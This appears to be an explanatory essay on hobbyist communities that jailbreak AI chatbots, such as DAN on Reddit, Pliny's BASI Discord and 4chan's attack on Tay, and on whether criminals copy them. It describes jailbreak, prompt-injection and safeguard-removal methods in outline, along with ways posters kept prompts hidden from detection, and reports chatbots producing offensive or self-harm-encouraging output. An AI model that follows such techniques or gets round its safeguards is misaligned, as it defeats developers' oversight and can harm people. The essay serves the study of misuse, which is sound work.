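# Public exploitation of AI products by online communities, and whether malicious actors follow

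## What does it mean to exploit an AI product, and what would it mean for malicious actors to follow?

To exploit an AI product is to make it do something that its developer tried to prevent or that its user never asked for. AI products here are models that the public or paying customers can use, including chatbots, image tools, programming interfaces and agents that carry out tasks on a computer. People have exploited them openly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. They post what worked on Reddit, Discord, X and 4chan, where others try it and improve on it. Many of the posters are hobbyists who probe these products out of curiosity, for fun or status, or to use them without restrictions, and who have no plan to harm anyone.

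A malicious actor, meaning someone who uses an AI product to defraud, attack, harass or injure others, can read the same forum threads as hobbyists. Whether malicious actors use what hobbyists find is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because "they will follow" can mean several things, each of which needs its own evidence. It also depends on what prevents users from getting harmful answers.

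### How developers protect a hosted product

Most people use AI through a hosted product. The model runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, and the user sends requests and gets answers. A safeguard is anything the developer does in this process to prevent misuse.

Developers build some safeguards into a model through training. A model that has only learned to predict text has not learned to refuse requests, so developers train it further on written examples of refusals and on ratings of its answers from people or other AI systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, says in its overview of the industry's methods that such training changes a model's surface behavior but leaves its underlying abilities intact. An unusual enough request can still draw them out. Developers then train on the attacks they know about, and attackers look for new ones.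 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts guided, describes this as a game of cat and mouse, since developers need specific examples of failure before they can train against them. The gains can still be large. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose the tests, and about one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals.

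Those requests then have to get past the safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those that look harmful. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes let harmful ones through, and a developer can choose which mistake is more common. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has its classifiers block some requests that are probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The company calls this overblocking a "safety margin", and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the margin for Claude Fable 5 was much wider than for any earlier model. Users see it as a refusal to help with something reasonable.

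Other safeguards work on accounts, and they take longer. GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes how a user whose requests repeatedly trigger a filter is usually flagged as high-risk, then perhaps warned, given reduced access or banned. Looking at whole accounts also catches misuse that no single request would reveal. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarizes each conversation and then analyzes the summaries together, and staff who watch social media and hacker forums for new methods. OpenAI makes its model refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that it rates as higher risk. Anthropic (2025) counted 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals in the first half of that year. The bans cover every sort of rule-breaking, and one person can open several accounts, so the total doesn't show how many criminals were banned.

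Developers can also offer the same model with different safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share one underlying model, but Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations and Fable 5 to everyone else.

A forum screenshot of a forbidden answer is evidence that somebody got past the refusals and the classifiers once, but it doesn't show whether the account was banned within days. A hobbyist may need only the one screenshot, whereas a fraudster who wants to run a business on the technique has to send thousands of requests from accounts that are monitored for abuse. The technique may also stop working soon. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government placed export controls on the model when it learned of this. Anthropic took the model offline for all users, trained a new classifier that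 blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July. The new classifier also flags harmless coding work more often.

### What changes when anyone can download the model

An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers produced by training, are available for anyone to download and alter. A user can run the model on a private machine, with no account for the developer to ban, and most of the safeguards above no longer apply. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that the user can switch off any separate filter, retrain the model until it stops refusing, and work unobserved.

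The developer also cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company returned to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, by Casper and colleagues' count. Hosting sites can remove a harmful copy, which deters casual users, but a determined person will find the files elsewhere.

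*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects to drawing the line here. Many developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples, and researchers have used it to remove safeguards from the hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as from the open-weight Llama-2. The objection is partly right, but the difference that matters seems to be that the hosted copy stays on the developer's machines, where the developer can inspect the customer's examples or close the account.

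Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one safeguard that stays with a model when its files are downloaded, because a later user has to teach the model that material. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to learning the subject later than defences added after the initial training did. The same document puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. A malicious actor who can accept the abilities of a few months ago may therefore be able to use an open-weight model instead of jailbreaking a closed one.

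### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and hidden instructions

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards exist to prevent. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes it as an attack by the product's own user. Suppose a homework helper for children is trained not to use rude words. A pupil who gets it to write one rude limerick has found a narrow jailbreak, which unblocks a single behaviour. A passage of text that makes the helper swear in essays, poems and arithmetic is a universal jailbreak, which unblocks the whole class of behaviour.

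Universal jailbreaks worry safety researchers more because they are reusable. Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, compares one to a recipe for repeatedly getting harmful and accurate information out of a model. The team had broken every frontier system it tested, up to the generation of GPT-5. The effort required varied greatly. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within half a year, and open-weight models were about fifteen times easier to break than closed ones. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help with cyberattacks.

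The mildest jailbreaks only reach into the safety margin, where the classifier was blocking harmless things out of caution. Anthropic put every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June 2026 in this group. The company was judging its own product, but its reason in the Amazon case can be checked. All the weaker models it tried could produce the same demonstration of an attack. The relevant measure is capability gain, or what a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what other available tools allow, and it changes over time. In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The gain would have been serious in December 2021, assuming that no other tool could find the flaw, but it is zero now that every scanner detects it.

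Prompt injection has a different victim, because someone places text where an AI system will read it so that the system follows that person instead of its own user or operator. For example, a web page about baking bread might include a line asking any visiting AI assistant to finish with a joke about penguins. A reader who asked for a summary of the page would then get the joke as well. NIST explains that this weakness arises because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads through a single channel. NIST calls this form "indirect" and also recognises a direct form, in which users type the overriding text themselves. The direct form overlaps with jailbreaking, so the term "prompt injection" is best kept for the indirect form.

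Hobbyists also like to extract system prompts, the page or so of hidden instructions that companies usually give a chatbot. A shopper who persuades a store's chatbot to print its prompt might learn that it was told to be cheerful and never to mention a rival store. How much this matters depends on the company. NIST notes that some businesses regard these prompts as trade secrets. Anthropic publishes its own and does not try to stop people from revealing them. A thread full of leaked system prompts can contain very little that would help a criminal, even if it looks like a serious security breach.

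### Copying, crossing over and independent arrival

"Malicious actors will follow" could mean three things. The first is copying, where malicious actors adopt a technique that hobbyists published. The second is crossing over, where hobbyists themselves go on to commit crimes. The third is independent arrival, where malicious actors reach the same misuse without help from hobbyists and "follow" only in that they may come later.

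The hypothesis that malicious actors copy public posts makes the most precise predictions. The misuse should begin after the post, use the posted technique, and decline when the developer blocks that technique. Matching wording, including typing errors, would be stronger evidence, and a fraudster's chat log with a link to the thread would be close to proof. Misuse counts against copying if it began before the post, used a different method, or needed no jailbreak because the model answered without one.

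Comparing texts will miss some copying, because a criminal who rewords a prompt leaves no match. Even a good match doesn't show that the criminal visited a hobbyist forum. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from forums, websites and public datasets and released the data for other researchers, so someone could pick up a hobbyist's wording from the dataset instead. Evidence weaker than a match shows very little about whether criminals copied. For example, AI Frontiers reports that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, which shows that criminals find them worth using. But they could equally well have copied those jailbreaks or arrived at them independently.

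Showing that hobbyists cross over into crime requires court files, account histories or interviews that place the same person among the hobbyists first and in crime afterwards. The order matters because someone who was already stealing passwords when they joined a jailbreak forum to look for tools was a malicious actor all along. The total number of people who have tried jailbreaking matters too. Ten convicted fraudsters with a history of jailbreaking would be stronger evidence if a hundred people had that history than if a million did. Shen and colleagues counted 803 accounts that had posted jailbreak prompts in roughly the first year after ChatGPT's release, but nobody counted the people who only read the prompts. If a large group of hobbyists were followed for years and committed hardly any offences, that would be strong evidence against this route.

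If malicious actors arrive at misuse independently of the forums, we would expect to find misuse that came before the forum posts, used methods that never appeared there, or relied on an open-weight model whose refusals had been removed. Such models are easy to obtain, since Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable the safeguards. But if a hobbyist retrained and shared the model, a criminal who downloads it is still copying the hobbyist, using a file instead of a prompt. Word-for-word matches with forum posts would also count against independent arrival, as would a fall in misuse after a hobbyist forum closed.

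If a jailbreak appears in March and a fraud in April, the order alone doesn't show that one led to the other, because hobbyists and criminals may both be responding to the same product launch. Shen and colleagues write that jailbreak prompts spread on Reddit and Discord from the day ChatGPT came out, and they also cite a security firm's report of cybercriminals using ChatGPT. Every new model gives both groups something new to try. Hobbyists post at once and in public, while crimes come to light late or never, so we should expect the posts to come first in the record even if no criminal had read them.

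Better evidence would come from comparing techniques that became public with similar ones that stayed private. Anthropic's draft scale rates techniques for "discoverability", giving the top score to one that is already public and zero to one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted finder has kept confidential. If copying is common, misuse should be concentrated among the public techniques, even after adjusting for how easy each one is to find independently. This comparison would still depend on developers' records, which probably understate independent discovery by an unknown amount because developers can monitor their own hosted products but not altered models on private machines.

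### When the playful act is itself the harm

Exploiting an AI product can cause harm even if no malicious actor later copies the technique. A teenager who gets an image tool to undress a classmate in a photograph, as a joke for the group chat, has already harmed the classmate. A prankster who plants instructions for AI agents on a web page may intend only a joke, but an agent with access to a stranger's files may carry out something worse.

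The word "hobbyist" describes a person's intentions, which are a poor guide to results. The useful evidence for this fourth possibility is whether there was a victim, what happened to them, and how often this occurs. Matching prompts and comparing dates will not reveal that. Looking only for known criminals who use forum techniques will miss these cases, and classifying them as copying will overstate how often copying happens.

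## Who probes AI products for fun, and why?

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) gives the fullest account of what hobbyists intend. It draws on interviews with 28 people who had been getting language models to misbehave, held in December 2022 and January 2023, the first two months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers started with the people posting most about it on Twitter, Slack and Discord, then asked each interviewee who else to talk to. The group included a distinguished engineer, an artist, several academics and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm, and some worked for Microsoft or Google. Nearly all were men. The researchers approached twelve people who weren't, and four agreed to talk.

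The researchers used grounded theory, which builds an explanation from what people say rather than starting with a hypothesis to test. They interviewed each participant by video for about an hour and asked them to share their screen and attack a model live. Two of the researchers labelled passages in three of the transcripts together, then invited one of the interviewees to become a co-author because they thought his knowledge would help. The three of them worked through twelve more interviews, and the first author did the last thirteen alone. They applied 265 labels to more than 2,000 passages, grouped the labels into 16 categories, and combined those into one model of what the activity is and why people do it.

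Participants had no agreed name for it. They offered "prompt engineering", "jailbreaking", "alchemy" and "spellcasting", among others. The researchers settled on "red teaming", a military term for playing the enemy to find your own side's weaknesses, and gave it a definition in five parts:

- **Limit-seeking:** the person wants something from the model that its creators did not want it to give. Getting help with a recipe doesn't count.
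- **Non-malicious:** the person has no wish to do harm or break the law.
- **Manual:** the person writes the attacks by hand, usually in ordinary language, and doesn't leave the work to a program.
- **A team effort:** people take one another's prompts from social media, change them and post the results, though few belong to any formal team.
- **An "alchemist" mindset:** the person mixes things to see what happens, without much idea of why any of it works. One participant compared it to hacking at something with a machete.

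Most participants did this for fun in their own time. One tried and failed to get a fight scene between Tom Bombadil and the Marvel character Drax, then asked for a story in which the two sat in a wood discussing their feelings, and liked that better. Another would start with an idle question and end up spending an hour or two on it. Many were also worried about AI, including one who wanted the public to see that OpenAI did not have its models under control. Some did it for a living or hoped to. Others enjoyed the attention, and one person's tweet of ChatGPT rewriting "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales* had reached about 100,000 people.

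Some people made a game of getting one forbidden answer from a model, such as how to evade tax, cook methamphetamine or raise the dead. An answer makes a good target because the model refuses to give it, whatever its topic, so the topics are a poor guide to what the players want.

### How much "non-malicious" is worth

Dolan (2025), in *LLM red teamers*, introduced the study to general readers as one of people who push AI to its limits "not for profit or malice". That is a fair description, but it reflects how the study defines red teaming and is not a finding about jailbreakers. A fraudster who types exactly the same prompts does not count as a red teamer, so no number of further interviews could turn up a malicious one. The study also requires red teaming to be a team effort, which excludes a criminal who keeps a good method secret. The definition therefore provides no evidence about what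 share of jailbreakers mean harm.

Inie and colleagues based their description of participants as well-intentioned on what 28 people told them about themselves, so it carries some weight as a description of those people. But the researchers concede that participants were unlikely to disclose anything illegal, so the lack of confessions is very weak evidence that none of them were malicious.

Recruiting through personal recommendations probably kept the sample among people who would be happy to meet a researcher, and people with employers and a public reputation have more to lose than an anonymous reader does. All but two of the 28 interviewees let the researchers thank them by name or pseudonym. But the researchers deliberately sought out the most active posters, who wrote much of what everyone else was reading. The interviews are therefore a good source on who supplied the early public jailbreaks,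 though they don't cover the readers. Making an interviewee a co-author gave the team an insider's knowledge, but it also let one of the people under study help decide how to describe them.

Even if the 28 participants had been a random sample of all jailbreakers and had all answered honestly, finding nobody malicious among them would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with about one in ten jailbreakers being malicious. The scene has also grown enormously since then. One participant estimated that it had at most a dozen active people on Twitter at the time.

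The study is good evidence that people with harmless motives exist and were prominent early on, and it describes those motives well. It can't show how common such people are among current jailbreak users.

### People who only want the refusals to stop

A population survey avoids the bias of talking only to enthusiasts. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened 3,270 UK adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. In June and July 2024 they questioned 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. Of these, 231, or about a quarter, had tried at least once to get something that the chatbot had deliberately refused. That is roughly one UK adult in eleven, or several million people. Their reasons were evenly spread, with 129 mentioning exploring the chatbot's limits, 121 entertainment and 120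 looking for specific information. About a hundred people gave more than one reason.

The question was broad enough to count somebody who had reworded a refused request once, even if the attempt failed and they had never heard of jailbreaking. The questionnaire also offered three reasons to choose from, none of which involved harming anyone. A worried patient or a would-be poisoner could choose "specific information". Anonymity should have made people franker than they would be in a recorded interview, but the survey couldn't measure malice because it never asked about it. It does show that trying to get past a refusal is ordinary behavior, so we can infer almost nothing about a person from the fact that they have tried.

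Only two respondents wrote in their own reasons. One was writing a book and wanted a gory scene. The other said that the chatbot had misread the request and that "I was doing nothing wrong". Both were annoyed by refusals they thought were needless. Early chatbots often refused harmless requests. The Star's *Jailbreaking AI chatbots is tech’s new pastime* (2023) opens with ChatGPT declining to explain how to pick a lock, although lock picking is a hobby with its own clubs. In the same article, Burrell, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, suggests that jailbreaks give people a sense of control over a new technology.

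Many users of companion and role-play chatbots also seem to want control. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about relationships with chatbots, found that discontent often followed what users took to be a tightening of the rules on sexual, violent or emotionally intense role-play, especially on Character.AI and Replika. One user wrote that a character who had been willing to have sex the month before would no longer accept a kiss on the neck. But many users of the same kinds of apps complained about unsolicited sexual advances from bots. The two complaints are consistent if users want to decide how the story goes.

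These users can switch platforms instead of jailbreaking. Posters in *Technically Love* recommended other platforms, mostly for their looser moderation. A respondent in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) found Character.AI's filter frustrating and looked for chatbots without one. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), which also analyzed Reddit posts about Character.AI, included a category for users moving to other services, which covered migration tools the community had built. Someone who moves to an unfiltered product has no need to use or write a jailbreak. Sexual role-play may therefore account for much of the demand for unrestricted models but less of the supply of new jailbreaking techniques.

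People who want a reputation have a reason to publish their jailbreaks, because nobody gets credit for one that stays private. Alex Albert, who founded the website Jailbreak Chat in early 2023, told Fortune (2023) that getting a forbidden answer was like unlocking the next level of a video game. He also collected other people's prompts, let visitors vote on them and started a newsletter that he said had several thousand followers. Prize money also draws people in. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports that some of the AI practitioners interviewed became interested in red teaming through competitions. But a prize can come with conditions on who sees the results, and the best-known jailbreaker turned one down for that reason.

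### Pliny the Liberator and BASI

About four hours after OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a pseudonymous user called Pliny the Prompter, now better known as Pliny the Liberator, posted a prompt on X that got past the model's safeguards. VentureBeat reported that month that the prompt got ChatGPT to write explicit lyrics and try to diagnose patients from X-rays. Pliny told VentureBeat that he had never jailbroken anything before language models, and that his contract work included some red teaming.

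He gave several reasons. He intensely dislikes being told what he can't do, and he enjoys beating a company's large staff of researchers. He wants people to see what current models can really do and to conclude that filters are fairly pointless. He believes in freedom of information, and he said refusals get in the way of useful things such as jokes, songs, and medical and financial analysis. He also thinks that removing an AI's "chains" makes a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. Most hobbyists would probably recognise some of these reasons, but the last is much less common in the interviews and surveys. It also affects his behaviour, because someone who sees safeguards as a wrong done to the model won't be satisfied when a developer makes them less annoying.

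Pliny launched a Discord server called BASI in May 2023. By his account, it began with a few Twitter friends who challenged one another to extract the hidden instructions of customised chatbots. Its stated aims are to teach prompting and jailbreaking, to advance red teaming, and to gather people wise enough to bring about a benevolent superintelligence. It had more than 15,000 members by spring 2025, and *Jailbreaking AGI*, Latent Space's notes to a December 2025 podcast interview, put the figure at 40,000. Discord counts include people who joined and never came back, so the number who write jailbreaks there must be far smaller. Pliny also leads BT6, a group of 28 hackers who vet newcomers for skill and integrity. BASI is not known for similar vetting, and Pliny's collection of jailbreak prompts is public.

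According to the same podcast notes, he sat out a $30,000 challenge from Anthropic because he objected to its bugs and judging and wanted the company to release the data that participants produced. He calls guardrails "security theater" and argues that locking down a closed model is futile when open models are close behind. The gap is a matter of months, so he has a point that safeguards won't last forever. They can still be worth having, because a few months can be enough time to fix the software that a new model can attack.

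Developers have responded to Pliny inconsistently. In 2024 he said that no company had ever banned him, although he had received his "fair share of warnings", and that those who had contacted him were impressed. OpenAI later banned his account and then reinstated it. It had reasons to do both, since a public jailbreak breaks its rules but also tests its product for free. Inie and colleagues report that developers were already using jailbreakers' public collections to find holes in 2022 and 2023.

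His own reports of success need some care. He told VentureBeat that nobody had ever fully patched one of his jailbreaks and that a few retries or changed words would revive them, but the same article says OpenAI patched the GPT-4o prompt. Both could be true if he was counting reworded versions. In 2026 he made a disputed claim about Claude Fable 5. That July he decided to withhold a technique, a departure from his principle of openness.

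### Dangerous answers as proof

Jailbreakers commonly prove that they have succeeded by posting the forbidden answer, such as a drug recipe. Posting a working recipe makes it available to everyone, including people who could never have managed the jailbreak, and it stays available after the developer has fixed the model. If the recipe is wrong, the post proves that the model stopped refusing but not that the model is dangerous. The person posting it usually can't tell whether the recipe works.

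People can show that a model will break its instructions without making it produce anything harmful. Inie and colleagues describe HackAPrompt, a global competition in which the aim was almost always to make a model print one fixed, silly sentence against its instructions. Such a test can't fully replace a dangerous request, because a model that prints the sentence might still refuse to discuss nerve agents, and a safety researcher needs to know whether it will. But the researcher can send the full answer to the developer and show the public a redacted one.

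A second objection is that publicity creates new jailbreakers. One of the 28 interviewees had heard this from a reader, who wished the interviewee had never written his post because it was turning jailbreaking into "a new passion". No other participant described getting negative feedback online, so critics in early 2023 were either few or quiet. When VentureBeat asked Pliny a year later about the dangers, mentioning fake images of Taylor Swift, he replied that responsible red teaming is the best chance of finding harmful weaknesses and patching them before they get out of hand. He then asked whether the user, the developer or the model is responsible for such a picture.

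His argument is a reasonable defence of telling people that a weakness exists. Another interviewee similarly argued that companies have to hear about prompt injection because there are some products they shouldn't build until somebody finds a fix. Neither argument requires publishing the dangerous answer itself. The second interviewee also distinguished between a rude reply that one person coaxes out of a chatbot and reads alone, which he thought hardly mattered, and an attack that affects other people. When a jailbreaker posts a working recipe, it falls into the second category.

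## How does one shared prompt become a large forum?

Crowds have gathered around exploiting chatbots in two ways. In 2016, users of 4chan, an existing anonymous message board, targeted Microsoft's chatbot Tay. From December 2022, a ChatGPT jailbreak called "Do Anything Now" (DAN) drew strangers together, and some of them went on to build forums just for jailbreaking. Those forums last only as long as people keep wanting new jailbreaks, whereas 4chan users had other topics to return to when Tay disappeared.

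### A forum that already existed

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenage girl, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Its engineers hoped it would learn how people talk online by talking to them. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), someone posted a link to Tay's account on 4chan a few hours after the release and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. Tay tweeted more than 95,000 times in its first 16 hours, and so many of the tweets were offensive that Microsoft suspended the account.

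The attack took little skill. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) reported that Tay had a function that made it repeat whatever a user dictated, and that many of the worst tweets appear to have come from it. Tay produced others without dictation. When somebody asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it answered that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum treats this as a sign that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language, but a crude text generator can also put the wrong names together without any influence from trolls, and one reply isn't enough to establish which happened.

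Microsoft described a coordinated attack on its chatbot Tay by "a subset of people". Many of them set out to offend, which doesn't fit the description of a hobbyist. One user got Tay to insult Zoë Quinn, a game developer who was already a frequent target of online abuse. Malicious actors were therefore in the first wave rather than following it. The episode was over within a day. The trick depended on one feature of Tay, so it was useless once Tay was offline, and Microsoft built its next bot, Zo, to shut down conversations about politics and religion.

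### From a post to a forum

DAN, a prompt asking ChatGPT to play a character that ignored its rules, began on r/ChatGPT, Reddit's general forum for ChatGPT users. People there were already swapping ways to make the chatbot play a part, such as a computer terminal or a "mean girl" with opinions on Israel and the Palestinians. A 22-year-old student, who gave reporters only the name Walker, posted the prompt in December 2022. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) recounts that the post rose to the top of the forum. Walker had spent about an hour and a half testing the prompt, Getahun reported in *Breaking ChatGPT* (2023). He said he wanted a neutral character because other users were already making "evil" ones.

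Other users pasted the prompt into their own chats and posted the results, including DAN's opinion that the CIA killed President Kennedy. They copied it so quickly that it is hard to say who posted it first. *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet jokes, credits a different Reddit user with the first guide, posted on 15 December, and quotes almost the same wording.

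Within days some users found that the prompt had stopped working, and they suspected that OpenAI had patched it. OpenAI declined to discuss DAN with The Washington Post, though that December its technology chief had said the company was updating ChatGPT's model every week. A patch is plausible, but users saw only refusals, and a jailbreak can also fail by chance. Shen and colleagues later tested 55 widely shared jailbreak prompts on a version of ChatGPT's model that was not being updated, and about three attempts in ten failed. If failures were independent, roughly one person in ten would fail twice in a row, which on a busy forum is enough people to start a thread saying the loophole has closed.

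Complaints like these helped whoever wrote the next version. One user wrote DAN 2.5 after noticing that certain words in the prompt made ChatGPT drop the character. Know Your Meme dates DAN 2.0 to 16 December, the day after the first guide, DAN 3.0 to 9 January 2023 and DAN 5.0 to 4 February. DAN 5.0, by a user called SessionGloomy, added an empty threat to the role-play and spread well beyond Reddit. One Twitter post about it got almost 7,300 likes in a day. Pirate Wires' *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt* counted about two Reddit comments disputing that it worked for each one that said it did. Versions 6.0 and 7.0 soon followed, along with a variant only a few lines long, according to Futurism's *DAN vs ChatGPT*.

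Patches explain only some of these versions. SessionGloomy told Getahun that he wanted to see whether he could get past the filters and how popular his post would be compared with other DAN makers' posts. He wrote a later version, DAN Heavy, because jailbreaking had gone quiet and because, as he told Pero in *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building*, he wanted to "join the leagues" of DAN creators. He also called jailbreaking a response to needless censorship. The version numbers probably helped by turning separate rewordings into a series that anybody could add to.

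Jailbreak prompts were much more common on a dedicated forum than on a general one. In the first version of their paper, which covers the months to May 2023, Shen and colleagues extracted 108 jailbreak prompts from 79,436 posts on r/ChatGPT, or one in every 735 posts. On r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a new subreddit devoted to jailbreaks, they found 73 in 456 posts, or one in six. The gap is more than a hundredfold, though the r/ChatGPT figure is too low because the researchers looked only at posts that users had tagged as jailbreaks. The new subreddit reached 12,800 members in six months, which put it in the top 5% of Reddit's forums, but its membership was only about half of one percent of r/ChatGPT's 2.3 million.

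Dedicated sites could also help settle arguments over which prompts worked. On Jailbreak Chat, Alex Albert's website, logged-in visitors voted a prompt up if it worked and down if it failed, and the site listed the prompts with the most net votes first. Voters could change their votes at any time, so a prompt's score could fall after a patch. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses these scores as a signal of how well a prompt had worked over its life. The signal must be rough, since someone who has moved on to a newer prompt has little reason to return to vote down the old one.

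### A year of shared prompts

The fullest record of this period comes from Shen and colleagues, who collected 15,140 prompts that people had posted between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources, including subreddits, Discord servers, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. About 9% of them (1,405) were jailbreaks. The researchers identified these mostly by users' own tags or by whether a forum or site was only for jailbreaks. To check this method in the first version of the study, three people labelled random samples of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, and almost always agreed. The Discord servers all came from a public directory, so the study doesn't show what happened in groups that didn't advertise.

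To find related prompts, the researchers counted the single-character changes needed to turn each jailbreak into each of the others. They linked the pairs that were similar enough, and an algorithm found 131 clusters among the linked prompts. The paper calls these clusters "communities", but they are groups of similar texts, not people. The original DAN and its close variants make up one cluster.

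About 90% of clusters held fewer than nine prompts. These small clusters averaged two accounts, two sources and 42 days between the first post and the last. The larger ones averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people share the prompts that work and let the rest disappear.

Their own tests only weakly support this. They had GPT-4 write 390 questions that OpenAI's rules forbid ChatGPT to answer, then put each one to ChatGPT five times with each of 55 prompts from the 11 largest clusters, 107,250 attempts in all. ChatGPT answered 41% of the time without a jailbreak and 69% with one. With a sample of 129 prompts from the smaller clusters, it answered 64% of the time, and 16 of those prompts worked more than 95% of the time. If obscure prompts did nearly as well as famous ones, a prompt's fame must have depended a good deal on who posted it, where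 and when.

The averages also obscure how little some users needed a jailbreak. ChatGPT answered 97% of the questions about political lobbying without one and 90% with one, because some of the jailbreak prompts were so badly written that they triggered refusals. For questions about illegal activity, jailbreaks raised the share it answered from 5% to 52%.

Few posters stayed for long. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, about 79% did so only once. Another 28 kept refining and sharing them for more than 100 days, with an average of nine prompts each. The busiest was a Discord account that shared 36 prompts on three servers over 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. These 28 regulars, 3.5% of the accounts, gave the scene some continuity, but by a rough calculation they supplied up to 18% of the jailbreaks, while one-time posters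 supplied up to 45%.

Most of the large clusters started on Reddit or Discord, and their prompts reached websites an average of 23 days later. The order is more reliable than the 23-day figure, because a prompt's first appearance in the data can be late by about that much. The study's earliest prompt from DAN's own cluster dates from 8 January 2023, more than three weeks after the guide that Know Your Meme dates to 15 December. After September 2023, more clusters appeared on websites. Some of these sites had begun to package a prompt and a model together as a service, and the forums helped promote them. Someone who uses such a service never has to paste a prompt or visit a forum, so if they commit fraud with it, the connection to a hobbyist will be hard to trace.

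Some Discord users tried to stop their prompts from spreading. One cluster of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the messages around these prompts, people asked others not to repost them on public platforms, so that the prompts would escape detection. They wanted to keep using their jailbreaks, whereas users competing for the top post on Reddit had to publish theirs. As a result, some jailbreaks became public only after months of private use.

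### Why patching keeps a forum busy

If OpenAI had never changed ChatGPT, readers could have copied one good prompt and left. Patching gives them a reason to come back. The number of working prompts in circulation is roughly the rate at which people post new ones multiplied by how long each one lasts:

working prompts ≈ new prompts per year × lifetime in years

Suppose a forum wants to keep one working prompt available. Members have to write about 1.5 new prompts a year if each lasts 240 days, and about 52 if each lasts a week. Readers have one working prompt either way, but with weekly replacements, members have a new prompt to announce, test and argue about every week, and anyone who wants to use it has to keep visiting.

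This assumes that each prompt arrives just as the last one fails. If the same 52 prompts arrived at random through the year, the forum would average one working prompt but have none about 37% of the time. To have at least one 95% of the time, it would need about three times as many, or 156 a year. The gaps would also bring people to the forum to ask whether anything still works.

Both lifetimes are within the range that people reported. Users complained that the first DAN prompt failed within days. In Shen and colleagues' tests, however, prompts from the large clusters succeeded 67% of the time on ChatGPT's June 2023 model, almost as often as on the March version (69%). Their success rate fell sharply only on the 6 November version, to 10%. That version refused even to do a harmless sum if the request came with one of the old jailbreaks, so OpenAI had probably added something that recognised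 the prompts themselves. Reworded copies often got through, and rewording raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to as much as 86% after about three tries. This kind of patch suits a forum well, because the old text stops working but members can fix it in an evening.

If patches were harder to get around, though, many visitors would presumably give up. If each prompt lasted a week and members found only one a month, the forum would have a working prompt less than a quarter of the time. Some developers may be approaching that point, since a model that takes Davies's professional testers hours to break would take a lot of effort for someone doing this for fun.

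*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) makes a related case from records of real conversations. It found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary chats, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking, and that the models' answers became less toxic over time. The paper concludes that human ingenuity has reached a practical limit and that defenders are pulling ahead. The finding about complexity is more convincing than this conclusion, because toxicity measures how offensive an answer is, and an inoffensive answer can still explain how to evade taxes.

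Shen and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts got longer through 2023, with peaks in the months when OpenAI updated ChatGPT. The prompts averaged 555 tokens (the word fragments that models process), about one and a half times as long as ordinary prompts. But longer prompts weren't significantly more successful. Writers may have just added another paragraph after each update. Taken with the conversation records, this looks more like a community that constantly replaced its prompts without getting much better at writing them than an arms race.

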